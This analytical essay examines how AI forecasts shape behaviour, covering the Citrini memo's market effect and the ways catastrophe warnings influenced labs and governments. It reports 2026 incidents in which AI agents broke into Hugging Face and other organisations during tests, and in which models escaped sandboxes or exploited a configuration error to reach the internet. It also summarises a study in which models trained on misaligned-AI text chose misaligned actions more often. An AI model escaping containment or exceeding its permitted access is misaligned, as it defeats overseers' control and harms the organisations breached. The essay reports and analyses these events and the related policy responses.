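Employers are the most important readers of these forecasts, but the forecasts' effect on them is also the hardest to identify. Executives who expect AI to do junior work may have got that idea from Amodei's warning, from a software salesman or from trying the product, and the surveys don't separate these influences. The other part of Amodei's forecast, unemployment of at least 10%, also depends less on its readers, because an employer that freezes hiring removes an entry-level job for as long as the freeze lasts, but the person who would have filled it can still find work elsewhere.

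## The Citrini scenario and the stock market

Investors who believe a forecast of job losses can sell shares the next morning, while employers who believe it may take a year or more to shrink their workforces. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo, set in June 2028, that looked back on an economy wrecked by AI. The next day, shares in several companies named in the memo fell by between 4% and 9%, apparently because many investors sold after reading it.

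The memo probably caused part of those falls, though nobody has separated its effect from that of other news. The memo has had no visible effect on unemployment. Even a much larger fall in share prices would explain only a small part of the unemployment Citrini described.

### A memo from the future

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario in which unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, falls 38% from its October 2026 peak (Citrini, 2026). In the story, AI works so well that companies lay off white-collar staff and spend the savings on more AI. Those workers did much of the country's spending, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too. Software companies default on their loans, and people with excellent credit records struggle to pay their mortgages.

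Citrini also named companies that AI agents hurt in its scenario. The agents shop for their owners and always pick the cheapest delivery app, which ruins DoorDash. They also avoid card fees of 2% to 3%, which hurts Mastercard, Visa and, above all, American Express.

The preface, reproduced in OODAloop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", and Citrini gave no probability, so it wasn't strictly a forecast. But someone who raised their estimate of such a collapse from 1% to 3% after reading the memo would still have a reason to sell.

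### Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.04% that Monday and the Dow Jones index fell 1.66%, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks close sharply lower amid AI displacement fears and revived tariff* (2026). Financial shares fell 3.3% and software shares 4.3%. The table lists the falls for individual companies, taken from *Stock Market Update* on Briefing.com, Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026).

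| Company | Change | What reporters linked it to |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | a new coding tool from Anthropic |
| CrowdStrike | −9.9% | competition from AI |
| KKR | −8.9% | worries about private investment firms |
| Capital One | −8.8% | fear that AI would reduce high earners' spending |
| American Express | −7.2% | the same fear, and Citrini's memo |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Citrini's memo |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | fear of AI displacement |
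| Visa | −4.5% | fear of AI displacement |

The best evidence that the memo mattered is which shares fell. American Express lost about four percentage points more than financial shares in general, and a central idea in Citrini's story was that AI would hurt the company by impoverishing high earners. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

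### Other reasons to sell

Investors had plenty of other news to consider. The Friday before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Trump exceeded his authority when he imposed tariffs under an emergency law, and he responded by threatening a 15% tariff on all imports. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs and investors dump potential* (Choe, 2026) led with the tariffs and put AI second. There was also tension in the Middle East, and a snowstorm had grounded most flights around New York, which hurt airlines.

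The timing suggests that tariffs weren't the main cause. Edwards (2026) reported in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization that Trump* that S&P 500 futures were down only 0.22% before trading began. According to Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, the index opened almost unchanged and rose briefly before software shares fell, followed by financial shares. The memo had also been public since Sunday, but many investors may not have heard of it until Monday. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, helped spread it on X.

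Investors had also been selling software shares for weeks. ServiceNow shares had already fallen 28% in 2026 and Salesforce shares almost 26% before the memo came out, according to a news report filed as testimony with the Oregon Legislature (2026). On 12 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies likely to lose out to AI (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again as Wall Street searches for next*). That was a bigger drop than on the 23rd. *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) describes the memo as the trigger for a fall that the weeks of selling had made more likely.

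An announcement Anthropic made on the Monday better explains IBM's fall. Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could help to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. IBM had its worst day since October 2000, according to The Edge Singapore.

### What an event study can separate

Economists estimate the effect of news on share prices by comparing each share's return with the return it would normally have had, given how other shares moved that day. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, did this for 31 companies. The abnormal return is

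*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

where *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the return on a benchmark group of shares, and *α* and *β* describe how the share moved with that group in earlier months. Gong's main interest was the COBOL announcement. He compared eight companies that sell services for old computer systems, such as IBM and Accenture, with 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use those systems. The benchmark was seven software and infrastructure companies.

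Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the sellers' abnormal return averaged −6.39% and the users' −2.61%. Without the 23rd, the figures are −0.92% and +0.26%. By subtraction, the sellers lost about 5.5% and the users 2.9% on the 23rd, when the memo, the COBOL announcement and the tariff news all reached the market.

The COBOL announcement explains why the sellers' shares did worst, but cheaper modernisation should help a bank that has old software, so the fall in the users' shares fits the memo better. The falls in American Express and Capital One, two of the 16 users, lowered the group's average return that day by one percentage point before any adjustment. But tariffs or worries about lending could also have hurt financial companies.

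The method would also largely miss a fear of AI that hit all software shares, because the benchmark includes ServiceNow and Salesforce. Gong calls the exercise exploratory. It shows that investors distinguished between types of company, but daily prices can't separate the effects of three pieces of news that arrived together. Minute-by-minute prices might do better, if somebody compared them with the time of Anthropic's announcement and the spread of the memo on X.

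### Citadel's rebuttal and the following months

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the reply on 26 February. Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. These figures contradict the opening of Citrini's story, in which layoffs begin in early 2026, but they can't rule out a collapse in 2027.

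Flight's longer-term argument is that replacing white-collar workers would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would raise the price of computing. People would then be cheaper for some tasks, and companies would stop replacing them there. The shortages of chips and turbines support this argument for the next few years, though less so after suppliers expand.

He also objected that companies invest the money they save, pay it out to shareholders who spend some of it, or pass it on to customers as lower prices. Demand collapses only if workers' income collapses and the owners of AI spend almost none of their gains. Lichtenberg mentions a possibility that would be bad for workers but much milder than 10% unemployment, a repeat of the "Engels' pause". This is the period in the early Industrial Revolution when British wages stagnated while output per person grew. The economist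 Robert Allen named it after Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, who had noticed the pattern.

The affected shares didn't bounce back at once. By the afternoon of 24 February, Visa and American Express were roughly flat, Mastercard was up 0.5% and Capital One was up about 4%, according to AssetMarketCap, a minor financial website. The wider market later recovered. The S&P 500 closed at 7,619.98 on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). That was about 11% above its close on the day of the scare, though the index can rise while card companies' shares stay down.

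Shares fell again that September day, after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. The S&P 500 lost 0.5% and technology shares lost 1.7%, although rising oil prices and bond yields also contributed. Investors sold this time because AI developers might slow down, unlike in February, when the concern was that AI might succeed too quickly.

### From share prices to unemployment

A share price depends on what investors expect, so it can change as soon as they change their minds. Investors can act on a forecast without believing it if they think other investors will believe it, just as depositors may withdraw money from a shaky bank because they expect others to. Unemployment changes only if employers and consumers act as well.

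In Citrini's scenario, the market booms until October 2026 and then falls 38%, so even its forecast of share prices was not about the reaction in February. Investors who sell early lower the peak. If they lowered it from 100 to 99 and the low was still 62, the fall would be 37.4%. The February reaction therefore does nothing to bring about the crash and may make it slightly smaller.

A fall in share prices could cause mass unemployment only if it lasted and then affected employers or consumers. It could affect employers by making it more expensive for companies to raise money. A company with a lower share price has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and its lenders may demand higher interest. This could hurt indebted software companies, but many large companies pay for investment out of profits. Bond prices also rose on 23 February, which lowers the interest rates on new bonds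 of the same kind. After a 1% fall in share prices, higher financing costs could plausibly hurt a few weak companies but are unlikely to hurt the whole economy.

Employers might also cut hiring because a falling share price worries their boards. Executives say they are hiring less in anticipation of AI, but none is on record blaming Citrini's memo or the market fall that followed it.

The effect on consumers is easier to estimate. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, estimates that American households own about $40 trillion in shares and assumes they spend 2 cents less for every dollar they lose. A 1% fall in share prices would therefore reduce spending by about $8 billion, less than 0.03% of annual US output. The memo's 38% fall would reduce it by about $300 billion, or 1% of output. By a common rule of thumb, 1% less output raises unemployment by about half a percentage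 point. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, so reaching the memo's 10.2% would require a rise of six points.

This calculation leaves out bank failures and other damage a crash can do, so it isn't an upper limit. But in Citrini's story, people lose their jobs first, and the financial crisis comes later because they and their former employers can't repay their debts. The fall in share prices is mostly a result of unemployment.

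### How falling shares could speed up AI adoption

Falling share prices could also lead to job losses without a recession. In Citrini's story, the most threatened companies become "AI’s most aggressive adopters". Software companies whose shares have lost 40% to 60% have to adopt AI, so they dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI tools. ServiceNow cuts 15% of its workforce. Because it charges for each user, it also loses revenue whenever its customers cut staff.

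A board that sees the share price fall wants a plan, and cutting costs to buy AI is an obvious one. This reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Bernard Marr, a business commentator, notes that companies such as Accenture link the use of AI to promotion and pay, but Accenture has reasons to do this whatever its share price. Companies that lose sales also have less to spend on AI. ServiceNow's shares had already fallen so far before the memo that any pressure on its board came mostly from earlier selling.

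Citrini's readers could also act to prevent the scenario. Alap Shah, who wrote the memo with the firm, called two days later for a tax on AI gains to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). If governments supported the incomes of people who lost their jobs, spending would fall less.

### Shiller's warning about fear

Robert Shiller, a Nobel laureate at Yale who studies how popular stories affect the economy, thinks fear of AI could cause a downturn even if share prices hold up. In a New York Times essay on 22 June 2026, excerpted in New Savanna's *NYTimes Opinion* (2026), he argued that such stories affect whether people buy a big house, pay for a private school or have children. If millions of people expect to lose their incomes and spend less, companies sell less and lay off workers, which seems to confirm the fear.

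Shiller's main example is the Great Depression. He argues that the 1929 crash itself made few people poorer, because only about 2% of American households owned shares, but it made many more unsure of their future income, so they stopped spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling*). He relied on a study by the economist Christina Romer, according to *Nobel laureate economist Robert Shiller* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). This is the right mechanism, but Americans in 1929 had just watched a real crash, and bank failures soon made the downturn worse.

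The other examples support him less. The Luddites, who attacked textile machines, and *R.U.R.*, a 1920s play about a robot revolt, show that people feared machines long before AI, but not that the fear reduced spending. Journalists called the downturn of 1957–58 the "Automation Recession", but economists later judged it an ordinary one, so it is an example of people wrongly blaming machines.

Shiller cites a recent paper that offers better evidence. After a 1935 radio address by President Roosevelt, spending rose more in cities where more people were exposed to radio. This comparison is closer to an experiment than anything else in the essay, and it suggests that a public message can change what people buy. But the message was reassuring and came from a president.

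A bad story about AI can build on fear that already exists. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans said they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Shiller also pointed to record lows in consumer sentiment and to reports that fear of AI was worsening a hiring freeze. The Yale Budget Lab, however, had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT came out. This suggests that the fear had outpaced actual job losses, as Shiller argued, but it also means that the fear hadn't yet caused many job losses.

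People often keep spending when they are gloomy about the economy. In June 2022, Shiller put the chance of a recession within a few years at 50% and said that fear could bring it about (Fortune, 2022). Consumer sentiment had fallen about 30% in a year, but no official recession followed in 2022 or 2023. This shows that a collapse in sentiment need not cause a recession, although one miss doesn't refute a 50% forecast. On 24 November 2026, AI shares fell while Americans' confidence in the economy rose (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*).

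Optimism about AI may have the opposite effect. Researchers at the Federal Reserve argued that hopes of higher productivity could already be raising prices, though they couldn't say by how much (Fortune, 2026). Rising prices are more typical of too much spending than too little. The effects of enthusiastic and alarming forecasts could therefore partly offset each other.

Fear alone would have to be extreme to produce Citrini's unemployment rate. By the same rule of thumb, six extra points of unemployment require about 12% less output. Consumer spending is around 70% of the economy, so it would have to fall by about 17%. The first cut could be smaller if each round of layoffs frightened more people into spending less, but the government and the Federal Reserve would then have time to respond. A mild recession is a more realistic result of the fear that Shiller describes.

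### The readings for prices and unemployment

The readings below are for the memo alone, given everything else investors and consumers had heard about AI.

| Outcome | Net dependence | Gross dependence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of the shares Citrini named, over a few days | positive, probably several percentage points for some companies | moderate to large | dated record, with other news on the same day |
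| Unemployment of 10.2% in June 2028 | probably positive, very close to zero | small | argument only |

Most of the difference arises because investors almost completely determine stock prices but have almost no influence over unemployment. Years of similar warnings from AI companies could affect unemployment more than one memo did, mainly by leading employers to stop hiring and households to save more.

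## Warnings of AI catastrophe

The people who build AI are among the readers of warnings that it could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. They have far more power over the outcome than investors who read about mass unemployment, who could do little to cause it. Some of the builders decided to slow down, while others decided to build AI before someone less careful did.

Governments have mostly responded to these warnings by testing AI and holding talks about it. The warnings also helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start a laboratory, which may have increased the danger. They contributed much less to the training pauses of 2026, which followed incidents in which AI agents entered systems without permission.

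### The founding of OpenAI

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might be impossible to control. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the book in a February 2015 blog post. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December.

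This dated record is good evidence because one of the people who acted had read the warning and gave the danger as a reason. In 2023 Altman also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI since the early 2000s, played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders had other reasons too. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, in 2014, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012. Even without Bostrom's book, somebody would probably have started a rival to Google, though perhaps later and without Musk's money.

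OpenAI's effect on the risk is harder to judge. Its researchers helped develop methods for training AI on people's judgements, which made models better behaved. But the success of ChatGPT pushed Google to rush out products it had held back. In 2021 some OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety left and founded Anthropic, which gave Google a second careful competitor.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

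In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement but had not signed the letter, which would have required them to pause training.

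The pause didn't happen. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. In July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, and said he would have preferred a pause but didn't think it was realistic. Altman, by then one of Musk's competitors, had reasoned the same way in 2015.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the warnings led governments to act quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government. The following month, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, and by May 2024 governments had agreed to form an international network of them.

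The warnings may not have caused the government actions that followed, since ChatGPT had already made AI hard for any minister to ignore. The evidence of their influence is strongest for Britain, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in the speech announcing the British institute. Their influence on Biden's order is less clear, because officials had been working on AI policy before either text appeared.

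None of these measures gave anyone the power to stop a company from training a model, and some didn't last. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The American institute, which was set up partly because of a shared danger, became CAISI and now supplies figures for arguments about an AI race.

### Incidents and warnings in 2026

Before the main warnings of 2026 appeared, the American government had delayed several models because of what they could already do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found that it had similar capabilities.

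In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to the incident and described it as a request to slow down. But the letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

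The employees also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Altman said the same week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI slowed down alone for a time in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in.

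At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks. The sequence suggests that the breaches prompted the pause.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to co-ordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports that he changed his position because AI was becoming better at building AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

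OpenAI paused training again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had its own agents try to break out of their environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI gave the escape, not Amodei's essay, as the reason for the pause, which came about a week after he published it.

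The essay's clearest effect was on outside scrutiny. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman almost immediately promised that OpenAI would do the same.

| Response in 2026 | Main cause on record | Part played by published warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Delays to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | the models' capabilities and export controls | none documented |
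| OpenAI's August pause | the Hugging Face break-in | none documented |
| Anthropic's August pause | probably its models' breaches of three organisations | none documented |
| OpenAI's September pause | a model's escape on to the internet | none documented |
| OpenAI's promise to admit independent evaluators | Amodei's essay | direct |

Years of warnings may still have affected how the companies interpreted the incidents. A company that had never heard of AI escaping human control might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security fault, repaired the sandbox and carried on. This is only a plausible argument, and the record more clearly shows almost the reverse effect, that incidents made the warnings more credible.

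### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins" and called the concerns "a hoax". He had opposed strict rules for AI since returning to office, so the essay probably didn't cause his opposition. Some members of Congress were more receptive to the concerns. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, discussed legislation on catastrophic risks, and Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, urged Washington to take the matter seriously.

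Other governments read the essay differently again. Amodei had also urged democracies to keep a lead over China that was "as large as possible" and to withhold advanced chips, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal a strategy to contain China, while Trump said that it helped China. European governments said that halting AI wasn't an option. (Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* notes.)

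On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) says that Vice-President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

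The accord came 17 days after the essay and includes a version of the outside scrutiny that Amodei wanted. But the summer's incidents had also pressured the White House, and nobody has shown whether the essay or the incidents mattered more. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

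### A pledge that depended on competitors

Competition can stop a company from acting on its worries about AI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

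Amodei was as worried as before. At the World Economic Forum in January, he had said that he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the remark. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a similar answer. On the yardstick, Anthropic still believed strongly in the danger, but the company would now do less for each point of belief.

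Under the new condition, published estimates of the competition also affect the decision to pause. Anthropic may be more willing to pause if it thinks it is eight months ahead than if it thinks it is one month ahead. The pause in August shows that the company will still stop some work without a pledge, but that pause was partial and lasted several weeks.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies on 13 September to "stop pretending you need anyone else’s permission" to slow down. OpenAI's actions give his view some support, since it paused twice that summer without an agreement, releasing GPT-6 Astra in between. Neither pause shows what would happen to a company that stopped for a year while its competitors continued.

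### "It is dangerous, so a careful developer must get there first"

Altman's email, Musk's decision to found xAI and Anthropic's revised policy all draw on the argument that if AI is dangerous, the safest outcome is for a careful developer to build it before a careless one does. The argument depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

The safety argument for racing to build powerful AI starts from the claim that such AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a developer's precautions affect how likely this is. Someone who denies the danger may still want to win the race for money or military power, but can't justify racing on grounds of safety.

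It must also be true that somebody else will soon build such AI anyway. This is plausible for any one company, because Google would have continued if OpenAI had never existed. But it isn't true of all the companies together. Each continues partly because it expects the others to, so the belief that a race can't be stopped helps to keep it going. The same may apply to countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

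The case for racing to build advanced AI also assumes that the winner would gain lasting influence. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States might lose, and that even a winner's advantage might not last, since some analysts expect spies to steal the technology. A rival that fears a decisive American lead might start a war while it still could. And a country would gain nothing by winning if it lost control of the AI.

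The developer must then actually be more careful than its rivals and stay that way under pressure. Most founders who enter the race probably believe they will. Anthropic's policy shows how a company can start by promising to stop and later make that promise conditional on being well ahead.

Finally, the careful developer reduces the overall risk only if joining doesn't make the others much more reckless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing laboratories would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20%. A careful newcomer has a one in three chance of winning, and its own AI would carry a risk of only 10%. If the others don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 16.7% (⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 20). But if the extra competition raises their risk to 25%, the overall risk is back at 20%. If competition also makes the newcomer less careful, raising its own risk to 15%, the others'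 risk only has to reach 22.5% to cancel the benefit.

I think the last premise is the weakest, because companies rarely account for the effect of their own arrival. But a leading company gains influence that an outside critic lacks. Altman would probably have found it harder to ignore a request for independent evaluators from his main competitor, who had already agreed to accept them, than from a small charity.

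### When a moratorium serves each country's interest

Roussel and colleagues show that the usual criticism of a moratorium, that each country would do better by cheating, depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race towards artificial superintelligence or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses develops the technology more slowly and without that risk.

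A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The other country gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both countries *C*, which can be any size. (In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a catastrophe was never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.)

If its rival is pausing, a country does better by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *p* − 1

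Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, 0.85 in this case. The country's chance of losing if both make the same choice is *p*, and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether anyone can develop superintelligence. The right side grows with *W* and *p*, because a country has more reason to race if losing is worse or more likely. If the rival is racing, the condition becomes

*C* ≥ (*sW*/(1 − *s*)) × (e^((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1) × *p* − 1

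The table gives the values of *C* at which a country switches from racing to pausing, with *σ* at 0.1. In the last two rows, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equals, *W* = 1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| One of two equals, *W* = 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
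| The leader, *W* = 1 | *C* above 0.4 | *C* above 4.3 |
| The follower, *W* = 1 | *C* above 2.8 | *C* above 13.4 |

When two equal countries compete over AI and the winner takes everything, racing is the only stable result if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the ratio is above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't. A country that puts the ratio at 5 should keep to a moratorium, but resume racing if it discovers that its rival is cheating.

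Good news can also make racing rational again. Suppose both countries put *C* at 2, so a mutual pause is stable, and safety research then reduces the risk of racing from 15% to 10%. The first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.2, and each country now gains by breaking the moratorium. In this model, a warning works by making a catastrophe seem worse, so reassurance can undo it. Trump said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", which implies an expected harm near zero. According to the model, a leader who believes that should race, even if the belief is false.

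The model's result doesn't directly support a ban under which nobody ever builds superintelligence, because one country still wins safely in the end even if both pause. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker who chooses once, and it leaves out elections and companies. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

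Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result for companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that would lose all their future profits in a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back until safety research catches up when the risk is high. Between these levels, either pattern can sustain itself. In that middle range, a widely believed forecast that companies will race could be enough to make them race, and a forecast of restraint could also come true.

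Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Independent evaluators inside the companies could help by letting each firm know what the others are doing. But in their other paper, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can sometimes make matters worse, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

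### Why a warning that people heed looks false afterwards

If warnings of AI catastrophe led governments to agree to a moratorium and it worked, no catastrophe would follow, and after some years people would ask whether the danger had ever been real. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that forecasts of disaster are especially likely to prevent what they predict, because they strongly influence many people with the power to act. An observer who sees only that no catastrophe happened can't tell whether the warning succeeded or was a false alarm.

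The ozone layer is a well-documented example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had found a hole in the ozone layer. British scientists reported one over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later in Montreal to limit CFCs. The most severe ozone loss never happened, so a reader today might think the chemists exaggerated.

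In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and their production had grown by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. They could estimate this because chemists understand how CFCs destroy ozone. AI researchers have no comparable model of what would have happened if OpenAI had not paused in August.

A forecaster can avoid some of the confusion by giving two conditional forecasts instead of one overall figure. In an invented example, two experts agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if governments and companies do nothing more and 5% if they respond well. One expert puts the chance of a good response at 60% and reports an overall risk of 15%. The other puts it at 90% and reports 7.5%. Their overall figures differ only because they disagree about how likely governments and companies are to respond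 well. An official who saw both conditional figures would also learn that the experts expect a good response to lower the risk by 25 percentage points.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that publishing two figures, one that allows for a good response and one that doesn't, would also help scientists be honest. Scientists who publish only the first may worry that the lower figure will discourage the response. If they publish both, they can give an alarming warning and an accurate forecast at once.

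### AI models as readers

Companies train AI models on text from the internet, which includes warnings about AI, so a model could learn to behave as the warnings describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI behaves. Extra documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these differences but didn't remove them. Because this was an experiment, it is good evidence that such text can affect a model. But the models were small by current standards, the researchers used AI to write the extra documents for the experiment,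 and choosing a bad answer in a test is very different from causing a catastrophe. The results suggest that companies should choose training text carefully, and that they can offset alarming documents with ones about well-behaved AI without asking anybody to stop publishing warnings.

### The reading on the yardstick

In the table, a positive effect means that publishing warnings has made an AI catastrophe more likely. The readings cover warnings since 2014, and the effect sizes are judgements.

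| Readers | Net dependence | Gross dependence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders of new laboratories | probably positive, size very uncertain | moderate to large | dated record of their reasons, argument for the effect on risk |
| Established laboratories | uncertain sign, small so far | moderate | dated record of the promise on evaluators, argument for any effect on the pauses |
| Governments | probably negative, small so far | moderate, potentially large | dated record for Britain's institute, weaker records elsewhere |
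| AI models | uncertain sign, probably close to zero | small | experiment on small models |

These effects are large in total, but nobody knows whether the net effect is positive or negative. That depends mostly on whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made AI more dangerous than Google and its other competitors would have made it without them. Governments could still change the net effect. The task force that Trump announced in October is considering whether laboratories should have to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027. If the law required laboratories to report incidents, officials would learn about them sooner, and in 2026 officials and companies acted on incidents much more readily than on forecasts.
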